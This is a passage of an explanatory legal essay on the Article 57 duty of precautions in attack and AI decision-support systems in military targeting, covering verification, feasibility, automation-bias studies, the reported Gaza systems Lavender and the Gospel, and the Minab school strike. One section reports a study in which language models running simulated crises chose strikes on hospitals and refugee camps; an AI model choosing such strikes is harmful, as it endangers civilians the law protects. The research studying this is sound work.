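# The duty of precautions in attack and AI decision-support systems in military targeting

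## What does Article 57 require, and what do AI decision-support systems do?

The duty of precautions in attack is a rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It obliges armed forces to take practical steps, before and during an attack, to spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty most fully. Some armed forces now make decisions governed by Article 57 with the help of AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), software that uses AI to give human decision-makers information or recommendations. IHL still applies to an attack when AI is used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with IHL, holds in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that IHL applies to all means and methods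 of warfare, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

Article 57 rests on two broader rules. One is distinction, which permits attacks only on military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. A military objective may be a person, such as a member of the enemy's armed forces, or an object. Under Article 52 of AP I, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A munitions factory easily qualifies, but opinions differ on cases such as a telephone network that serves both soldiers and households.

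Proportionality allows for some civilians near a military objective being killed or injured in an attack, but prohibits the attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attacker can respect both rules and still break the law by failing to take a practicable step that would have spared more people.

### The duties in order

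Treaties had long included a duty to warn civilians, but before 1977 lawyers had to derive the other precautions from custom and from a broad reading of the Hague and Geneva Conventions. AP I then listed the precautions, and Quéguiner, an ICRC legal adviser writing in his own name, goes through that list in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006).

Article 57(1) requires armed forces to take constant care, in the conduct of military operations, to spare the civilian population, individual civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner argues that this is a duty in its own right, although many readers take it for a preamble because its wording is so general. He points out that the second paragraph of the article applies to "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the enemy, whereas the first applies to "military operations", which also include troop movements,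 manoeuvres and, according to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, any other activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Because the first paragraph covers more than the second, it must have some content of its own. On the commentary's definition, the duty of constant care plausibly applies to the use of software to compile lists of possible targets long before anyone orders a strike, even if that work is not yet part of an attack.

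The next three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes more people than the officer who gives final approval. Planners and commanders seldom see a target themselves, and rely on information from analysts, informants, aircraft and satellites. In Quéguiner's account, everyone who supplies or uses this information bears responsibility: the intelligence service for unreliable information, and the planners and commanders if they had reliable information but still decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

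Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, such as a hospital has, and that no other provision of the protocol forbids attacking it. The duty requires effort but does not guarantee a result. States do not have to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but commanders must use the most effective means reasonably available, seek more information when in doubt, and check again if time passes between the decision and the strike. Quéguiner considers bombing on mere suspicion a violation in itself. He gives an example from Iraq in 2003, where US forces reportedly located senior Iraqi figures by intercepting satellite telephones and struck buildings without firm knowledge of who was inside. Tracking a phone locates whoever is carrying it, who may not be the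 target if the target has changed phones. Quéguiner would require attackers to know a specific individual's name and function for certain before attacking that person.

The law is less settled on how sure a commander must be. AP I presumes civilian status in case of doubt, and Quéguiner says the commander must be "convinced", but Article 57 gives no figure. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* against looking for a single threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces do not use one in practice.

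A commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system to collect and evaluate information" on potential targets, and must direct the forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. This interpretation of the duty to verify targets is often repeated in writing about AI. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, attributes it to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It comes from paragraph 29 of the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, written by a committee that the Prosecutor set up in May 1999 to advise on whether to investigate NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee worked only from documents, most of them public. The passage is a sensible reading of the treaty, but it is advice to a prosecutor and doesn't have the authority of a judgment.

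The same paragraph calls the obligation "high but not absolute" and leaves commanders and aircrew some discretion over which resources to use. It adds that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate. Quéguiner accepts this but adds that each incident still needs its own review, and that the force must adjust precautions that have led to civilian losses. Information also needs sound analysis once it is collected. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* points out that undue reliance on vague or incorrect analysis can distort target identification, the proportionality assessment and warnings to civilians.

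Article 57(2)(a)(ii) turns from what to attack to how. Planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid incidental harm and in any event to minimise it. "Methods" covers a good deal:

- Timing. In 2003 US forces tried where possible to bomb Iraqi urban areas at night, when people had left the streets.
- Place. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq gave up the idea of an amphibious assault on Kuwait City, partly to avoid urban fighting.
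- Angle. Pilots in the same war had advice to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and miss the houses.

"Means" refers to weapons. Most writers deny that there is a general duty to use the most precise weapon available, and some object that such a duty would hold rich armies to a stricter law than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on what each side has. In his view, a state need not buy precision weapons, but once it has them it must use them where practically possible.

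The third duty, in Article 57(2)(a)(iii), is to refrain from launching an attack that would breach proportionality. Planners must therefore estimate incidental harm in advance, which requires information about the target's surroundings as well as the target itself. They often lack the time to do this. Human Rights Watch, in an account of the 2003 war that Quéguiner relies on, found that the American procedure for estimating harm usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance but badly for targets that appeared suddenly.

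The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), applies at every level, not only to planners and deciders. Even a pilot or tank driver must act once it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999 NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that planners believed to be a military convoy. Doubts arose because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. NATO suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent in a slower aircraft to look, and called off all further attacks when it learned that civilian vehicles were among the military ones. By then, according to the ICTY committee, 70 to 75 civilians had been killed. Quéguiner judges that the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but that does not settle whether they should have had them sooner.

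This duty applies even when someone is following orders. A planner may judge that destroying every bridge on a river is proportionate as a whole, and a driver cannot be expected to recalculate that. But a driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under a bridge must hold fire, at least until they can leave or superiors confirm the order in light of the new facts.

Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The need for surprise can be such a circumstance. A warning has to be clear and early enough for people to act on it, but not so early that they stop believing it. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities about the Serbian broadcasting station in Belgrade on 12 April 1999 and bombed it eleven days later, when the threat no longer seemed plausible. A warning does not turn those who stay behind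 into targets, and the attacker still owes them every other precaution.

Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can gain a similar military advantage from any of several objectives must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Quéguiner's example is a choice between a telephone exchange and transmission lines far from any town. Article 58 also gives defenders duties. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, calls these "passive precautions".

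### "Feasible" and the reasonable commander

The word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to choose means and methods of attack, and its meaning was disputed from the start. When Britain signed AP I, its delegation took the word to mean what was practicable in all the circumstances at the time, "including those relevant to the success of military operations". That seemed to let a belligerent put its military interests first. When Britain ratified the protocol, it amended its declaration to include humanitarian considerations. Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same interpretation, and in 1996 states wrote it into a revised treaty on mines and booby-traps. The accepted meaning today is practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

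That definition lists the factors to consider but not how to weigh them. Wolf proposes that a measure is feasible when its humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it would save, outweighs its military disadvantages. These may include slower operations, extra staff time, danger to the attacker's own troops, or real targets that escape. This is one scholar's reading, and it assumes that someone can estimate both the benefit and the disadvantages. It does show how the duty of precautions differs from the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which applies regardless of any military disadvantage.

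A duty to do what is practicable allows for honest mistakes. A state has not necessarily broken the law if a weapon veers off course through a fault, or if careful analysts mistake a civilian building for a depot, but it has if its analysts were negligent.

The usual standard for judging what was practicable or excessive is that of a reasonable commander. The ICTY committee suggested it in its discussion of proportionality, after observing that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. The tribunal's judges made the test more precise in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected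 excessive civilian casualties.

This test excludes hindsight. The court that tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose forces devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark during the Second World War, applied an earlier form of it. The court acquitted him of wanton devastation because, even if he was wrong to think the destruction necessary, his error was not a crime. But because the test requires "reasonable use" of information, a commander who ignored available information, or never asked for it, cannot plead ignorance.

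### States outside the treaty

Treaties bind only the states that join them, and several states relevant to this topic have not joined AP I. The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed on 12 December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel has not signed.

For these states the duty rests on customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. The ICRC's study of that law is the main reference. In *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) find that state practice establishes Rule 15, which combines constant care with the duty to take all feasible precautions against incidental harm. Rules 16 to 21 add specific duties on verifying targets, choosing means and methods, assessing the effects of an attack, controlling its execution,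 warning civilians and selecting among targets. The principle goes back at least to a 1907 Hague convention on naval bombardment, and no state has made a reservation to Article 57(1).

A finding of custom would be open to objection if it rested mostly on the conduct of treaty parties. In a companion article, Henckaerts (2005) explains that the study treated widespread ratification only as an indication of custom and counted the practice of non-parties as important evidence for or against a rule, depending on whether it was consistent with the rule or contrary to it. Researchers in nearly 50 countries, including the United States, Israel and Iran, reported on their own state's practice.

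The study also finds that Rules 15 to 21 apply in non-international armed conflicts, such as most wars between a state and an armed group, where treaty rules on the conduct of hostilities are much sparser. Wolf is slightly more cautious, calling the verification duty "likely" customary in both international and non-international conflicts. On either view, a state that has not joined AP I cannot safely treat precautions as optional.

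### What the software does

Computers have supported military decisions for decades, many of them by running rules that human experts wrote in advance. Newer systems use machine learning and large language models, which can combine data from many sources. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reserve the term AI-DSS for these newer systems. An AI-DSS may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a course of action or a target. Lavender and the Gospel, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, propose targets.

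Military doctrines divide targeting differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense them into four phases that often overlap or loop back in practice. In the first, commanders set the campaign's aims. AI-DSS probably play little direct part in this, though wargaming software may influence those aims.

The next phase is target development, in which staff identify targets, put them on lists and choose the means of attack. AI-DSS bear most directly on verification in this phase. Software can nominate a person because data on their daily movements and contacts resemble data on people already under suspicion, and it can rank the nominations. One American company has advertised a chatbot, reportedly trained on material including military doctrine and IHL, to help choose the munition for a given target. Some commentators think software could also help protect civilians in this phase by mapping critical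 infrastructure, which could improve estimates of incidental harm.

During the third phase, when forces carry out the attack, AI-DSS can track a target, report its location or indicate which weapons are available. Afterwards, these systems can help assess the damage, which should in principle show whether the force's estimates were right. The duties in Article 57 apply at different points in this sequence. Verification and the estimate of harm belong largely to target development, and the duty to cancel belongs to execution, so one system may affect several precautions, or several systems may contribute to a single decision.

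An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It works only in the execution phase. It does not have to contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. Its users decide in advance which types of target it may strike, and it then attacks anything its sensors match to those types. With an AI-DSS, a person decides whether to carry out each particular attack. Wolf treats this human decision as part of the definition of an AI-DSS, though how much judgement the law requires of that person is disputed.

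The same equipment can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its settings and the orders in force. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas an AI-DSS that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a human accepts its output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limiting beforehand what the weapon may do, where and for how long, and on keeping a means of stopping it. For an AI-DSS, Blanchard and Bruun emphasise whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept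 a machine's output without enough scrutiny, weakens that safeguard. Omissions also weaken it, because an operator can reject a wrongly proposed target but has no output to reject if the software fails to show that a family lives next door.

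## How can attackers take these precautions when software proposes the target?

Most legal writing on AI-DSS and the duty to verify targets concerns how much time the person approving the software's proposals has, or how readily they trust the machine. Wolf divides verification into stages to find precautions that attackers can take at other points. First, someone decides which class of people or objects the law allows the force to attack, a step he calls legal qualification. The force then chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class, chooses the features to sort by, and does the sorting, which ends with a human confirming or rejecting each proposal. Finally, it identifies and locates those on the resulting list.

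Ordinary targeting seldom requires attackers both to classify a person and to identify them. A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform classifies that person on the spot and doesn't need to know their name. A team sent after a particular general has to recognise the general, whose status is already known. A list compiled from data requires both steps, and each adds its own errors.

The usual commentary does not make clear whether Article 57 covers every stage, because its examples mostly concern legal qualification, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty would fail in its purpose if it stopped there. He imagines planners who carefully study a factory and correctly conclude that they may attack it, but then order the bombing from so high up that the pilots hit a similar-looking civilian factory. Some writers already treat the 1999 bombing of the Chinese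 embassy in Belgrade as a failure of verification, although the attackers had simply mistaken it for another building. Wolf concludes that the duty applies wherever a mistake could put a civilian under attack, and it is hard to see a good argument for the narrower view.

### Deciding what may be attacked

Wolf finds few signs that states want software to handle legal qualification. In Gaza, people presumably decided that members of Hamas were lawful targets, as they would have without an AI-DSS. But when a language model drafts the plan, an officer who accepts a proposed strike may also be accepting an unexamined judgment that the target is lawful.

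*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models chose targets in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six anonymous countries and chose up to three actions per country on each of 14 turns. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

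LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian strike in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation respectively, out of a possible 252 actions, so these strikes were a small share of decisions even though they occurred in many of the simulated crises. Dual-use strikes were far more frequent, at roughly 15 to 17 per simulation, with no significant difference between the models. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average figure rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

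Newer models have since replaced all three, so the rates are no guide to current systems. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes, and no humans played the same scenarios for comparison. The models were also running whole countries rather than advising an officer who could reject their advice. Still, the menu identified the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so failure to recognise it does not explain why the models chose it. The models also produced different results under identical conditions, so the choice of model can affect civilians. A force would need very few resources to test a model this way before adopting it.

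### Choosing the features and the threshold

Choosing how to classify targets can itself be a precaution. If analysts make fewer mistakes without an AI-DSS but take longer, keeping the slower method may spare civilians, though analysts would find fewer targets. Wolf adds that software isn't inherently less accurate, so analysts could instead make fewer mistakes with an AI-DSS.

The next choice is whether the system uses legally determinative features or proxy features. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes someone a lawful target. If a person may be attacked because they are carrying munitions for an armed group, a system that detects them doing so is using a determinative feature. A proxy feature only correlates with such a fact. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets due to their membership in the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is evidence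 of that membership.

A uniform is usually very good evidence that someone is a lawful target, but many armed groups don't wear uniforms. Without them, a system can combine weaker signs into a score. Press reports about Israel's Lavender system mention signs such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. None of these makes anyone a lawful target, and war can weaken them as evidence, since families fleeing bombardment also change address. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten of a system's features might have a 90% probability of being a target, and someone who shows eight might have a 70% probability. The attacking force must decide what score is high enough to treat someone as a target.

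To illustrate the effects of that decision with invented figures, suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and a system scores every adult.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Share of civilians flagged (false-positive rate) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 15,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 970 |
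| Civilian share of flags | about 26% | about 6% |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 15,000 |

A developer could truthfully advertise that the looser system wrongly flags only 1% of civilians, yet a quarter of the people on its list would be civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by more than 30 to one. When Wolf writes in his examples of a "rate of false positives" of two in ten, he means that two in ten of the people flagged are civilians. Statisticians normally use the phrase for the share of all civilians whom the system flags.

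The first precaution Wolf proposes at this stage is to establish that civilian share, because nobody can judge the value of an improvement without knowing it. This is difficult because someone has to find out independently who the people in a sample of the list really are, and do so again when behaviour changes.

Moving to the stricter threshold removes 8,730 civilians from the list, but also 12,000 fighters. Under Wolf's proposed feasibility test, the attacker must make the change if sparing those civilians outweighs missing those fighters. He says this weighing need not follow the standard of the proportionality rule, but he does not say how many civilians must be spared to justify missing one fighter. The test is more useful for judging improvements to a system. Halving the errors saves many people if 20 in 100 of those listed are civilians, but far fewer if one in 100 are, so the law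 could require an expensive improvement to a poor system but not to a good one.

However, if an extremely high share of the people listed are civilians and human review does not correct this, Wolf thinks attacks based on the list may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful regardless of what a better list would have cost.

### What a human check can catch

In verification, the reviewer's job is to find the civilians whom the software has wrongly listed. According to Wolf, the reviewer can do this by applying a feature that the software has not used, or by looking at some of the same data and asking whether the proposal seems right.

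The value of the first way depends on the new information. Wolf's example, from press reports on Lavender, is a check that the proposed person is male. If half of the 9,700 civilians on the looser list were women, this check would quickly remove 4,850 civilians and reduce the civilian share to about 15%. It would not identify the civilian men, for whom a recent observation or a report from an independent source could help but would take longer to obtain.

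The second way is weaker. A reviewer may notice that a record belongs to someone else or that a source is unreliable, but nobody can retrace how a large number of features produced a score, especially at the pace of military operations. Wolf thinks the success of this kind of review probably depends on how much time is available, how reviewers are selected and trained, what hours they work and how understandable the system is.

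Reviewing all 36,700 names on the looser list takes about 204 hours at 20 seconds a name and about 12,200 hours at 20 minutes a name. Fifty reviewers working eight-hour shifts could finish the quicker review in half a shift, but the slower one would take them about a month without a day off. The extra time is most useful when reviewers have new information to consult, because spending 20 minutes rereading the same score may achieve little.

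Automation bias could cause even a well-resourced review to fail. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. Experiments so far have had mixed results on whether reviewers defer to the machine, though legal writers often assume they will.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports a study that used a replica of a real targeting system. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information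 came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed this difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

A reviewer can distrust software without being good at catching its mistakes. One who simply approves fewer AI proposals of every kind rejects real targets as well as civilians wrongly proposed as targets. Explanations made people more willing to accept the software's advice, but that helps civilians only if the explanations also expose bad proposals.

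In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured mistakes in identifying aircraft. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received a recommendation, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong. They could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

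In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages are of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The groups failed to take up correct advice at similar rates (44.4% and 45.1%), but the study could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. It also did not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software raised no alert.

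Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, and it is a reason to give reviewers the measured error rate of the system they are using. However, the same paper cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers of the stricter list, where about 94 names in 100 are fighters, might therefore miss a larger share of the civilians on it.

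Automation bias also seems to depend on who reviews the software's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies among the nine that did the same. Training may therefore help, although most of these experts were not working under fire.

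People may also ignore software that tells them only what they can already see. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI that labelled the people and objects on screen. The labels made no significant difference in straightforward scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. Someone reviewing a list of names cannot see the target, so independent evidence is even more important. A force could measure how well its reviewers are doing by mixing the records of known civilians into the list and counting how many the reviewers catch.

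### Finding the person and estimating the harm

Even a correct list can lead to an attack on the wrong person, because locating a listed fighter also means identifying the person at that location as the fighter. Software can do this directly, by matching a face, or through a proxy such as a mobile phone. Requiring a stricter match again means fewer wrong identifications but more missed targets. If the system in the invented example located the wrong person 5% of the time, attempts to attack all 27,000 correctly listed fighters would include 1,350 attacks aimed at somebody else.

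The place of attack also affects who else will be hurt. Wolf observes that striking people at home, as Israel reportedly did using a system called "Where's Daddy?", appears to maximise incidental harm. The duty to choose means and methods that minimise harm and the rule of proportionality both address this problem, and both require an estimate of who is nearby. Identifying the target more accurately does not solve it.

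Software can produce such estimates quickly, but Jessica Dorsey, who co-wrote the article on the targeting cycle, objects to substituting numbers for the proportionality judgement. A probability is a reasonable partial answer to whether someone is a fighter, which is a question of fact, but deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive means weighing it against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey calls it a fallacy to think that measurable inputs can settle such a question. She traces the habit to Vietnam, where American forces scored pacification village by village using subjective and sometimes manipulated data.

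Dorsey's main modern example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs approval from higher up. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, a figure of 35 meant an urban strike had to go to the US Secretary of Defense for approval. These cut-offs were meant to decide who approves a strike, not what the law permits. Dorsey worries that deaths below the cut-off come to seem acceptable, and that planners stop looking for precautions that would have avoided them. She sees proportionality as a last safeguard, for harm that remains after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Estimation tools also tend to omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, and a count of deaths leaves out displacement, psychological injury and lost livelihoods.

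This objection is strong against treating an estimate as the final judgment, but weaker against using it as evidence, because Article 57 requires attackers to form some expectation of harm, and a vague impression is no safer than a number with known gaps. Dorsey herself wants armed forces to compare their estimates before a strike with what they find afterwards, which requires consistent measurement.

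A fixed threshold for expected civilian harm could also restrain attackers. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are concerned that AI-DSS will generate so many lawful targets that forces stop holding back. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 targets in a year and a system finds 50 in a day. One response they consider is to presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds the threshold. This would change existing law, and Dorsey's point about anchoring would still apply to harm just under the threshold.

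Prediction may also widen the range of harm that a commander has to consider. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. A planner without a model of the grid knows that an attack would probably cause a blackout but has little idea how long it would last or what else would fail. Software that simulates the network could estimate which districts would lose power, for how long, and how this would affect the water supply and hospitals. Geairon argues that the legal rules stay the same, but more harm counts as foreseeable and commanders are expected to be more diligent.

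The argument fits the reasonable-commander test because a simulation adds to the information available to the commander. Quéguiner's reasoning about precision weapons implies that a state with such a model would have to use it where practicable. It is unclear how often armed forces have one. Geairon says that there is little public documentation of how militaries use these tools, and uses examples from civilian power management and disaster planning to show what they could do.

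The models can also miss harm. Wartime data often leave out improvised repairs and the informal routes that aid takes to reach people. A school near a target may serve as a shelter or community centre, and its loss is hard to quantify. A commander who treats the simulation as complete could overlook consequences that an engineer or aid worker from the city would have pointed out.

All these findings go out of date. Between the day a system lists someone and the moment of attack, that person may have surrendered or been too badly wounded to fight, someone else may have their phone, and a family may have moved in next door. Rechecking requires new information on each point, because running the same software on the same data will only repeat the earlier answer. A second look, like the one NATO took near Djakovica, can let a real target escape, and Wolf would count that as a military disadvantage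 when deciding whether the check was feasible. But feasibility does not limit the duty to cancel or suspend, so the attacker must stop the strike if the check shows that the target is a civilian or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

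## What do the reported uses in Gaza and Iran show?

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists and from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which disputes their accounts. The officers' accounts appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In November 2023 they reported on the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024 their reporter Yuval Abraham, relying on six officers who had served in the war, described two more systems, both concerned with people.

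According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The army chose the score above which a person was listed as a target. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 people. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes.

The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had been right in 90% of cases, and that officers could then adopt its list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The army assumed that the armed groups had no female fighters, so it treated a woman's name on the list as an error.

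If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. This is only a rough estimate, because it rests on one early sample and the threshold reportedly changed. According to the officers, the people misidentified included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

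### The Israeli reply

The IDF told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that some of the claims were baseless and that others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It published a longer explanation on 18 June. Michael Schmitt, who wrote the article on uncertainty in targeting with Schauss, sets out the Israeli position in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

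On this account, the Gospel deals only with objects. It combines information that analysts entered earlier from many sources and suggests structures that might be military objectives. An analyst must then assess each suggestion under a standard procedure based on the definition in Article 52 of AP I, which Israel accepts as customary law. Analysts can apparently look at the raw intelligence and may reject the suggestion. If they accept it, at least one more senior intelligence officer reviews their conclusion, and a separate planning cell, which includes legal advisers, decides whether and how to attack. The Gospel does not estimate incidental harm, so the planners must estimate it themselves.

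The IDF's description of Lavender differs much more from the journalists'. The IDF calls it a database for analysts who already suspect someone, perhaps because of an intercepted call about a rocket attack. They can query it to see everything the army has collected on that person. The IDF says Lavender does not produce a list of people approved for attack, and that the same later reviews apply.

Part of this disagreement may arise because the IDF describes what its directives require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, and soldiers under pressure do not always follow directives. But the two accounts also conflict on whether Lavender scored people and put those above a threshold on a list. The IDF has not published its procedure. The public also does not know how many of the listed people Israel attacked, how often it repeated the accuracy check,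 or how many people died because Lavender had misclassified them.

### Could this process satisfy Article 57?

Schmitt does not consider either system inherently unlawful. A modern army collects more information than its analysts can read, and attackers sometimes hit the wrong target because a relevant report did not reach the people who needed it. Software that brings such reports together should help with verification, and Schmitt thinks that failing to use it could, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take feasible precautions. He also thinks criticism of the 20-second review ignores its context. The review is only one step in a series, and judging it requires knowing how the software produced its output and what happened afterwards.

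That is partly persuasive, but it depends on the later steps testing whether the person is a fighter. A planning cell can choose the weapon carefully, estimate the harm to neighbours and still take the target's status from the list. If Abraham's sources are right, nobody checked that status again after the 20-second check. Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems, and he finds reports of analysts accepting outputs without further assessment "especially troubling". He also expects many commanders to trust their own judgment over a machine's, as the Israeli participants in *Black Box Warfare* did, but neither tendency establishes what happened in Gaza.

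If the 90% figure was accurate, some lawyers might accept that it met Schmitt's standard for attacking, which is reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful. Article 57 would still require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, including any easy check, even when the probability is already fairly high. Soldiers under fire from a building may have only seconds, but a suspected junior militant asleep at home usually poses no immediate threat, so the attacker can often take the time to consult another source, at the risk of losing track of the person. On the reported facts, it is hard to see why circumstances would have allowed only 20 seconds for so many targets of this kind.

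### Attacks on people at home

Abraham's sources said the IDF attacked people at home because they were easiest to find there. They also said that in the early weeks the IDF accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often used unguided bombs on such targets to save more expensive bombs. The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said it assesses proportionality for each strike.

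Even if every name on the list had been correct, the army would still have had to minimise incidental harm. A militant is most likely to be with a spouse, parents and children at home, and an apartment building also houses neighbours. An alert that someone has come home therefore also indicates that civilians are probably present. The attacker has to consider whether it could strike the same person on the road or at a military site, or use a weapon that would damage one room and leave the rest of the building standing.

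An army could argue that it can find some militants only at home because they spend the rest of their time in tunnels. That may make the alternatives impracticable in a particular case, but it would not justify making home the standard place of attack. The strike would also still have to be proportionate, and killing a junior fighter brings much less military advantage than killing a senior commander. The reported saving on bombs is also a military consideration because guided weapons are scarce, but it is a weak one when a cheaper bomb brings down a whole house.

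The same sources described strikes on homes that the target had already left. Sometimes hours passed between the alert and the bombing, and nobody checked again that the target was still there. In those cases the attack killed a family and gained nothing, and another check shortly before the strike might have prevented it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

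There is no final death toll from the school strike. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put it at 165 or more, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media gave 168. Later counts are lower. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children.

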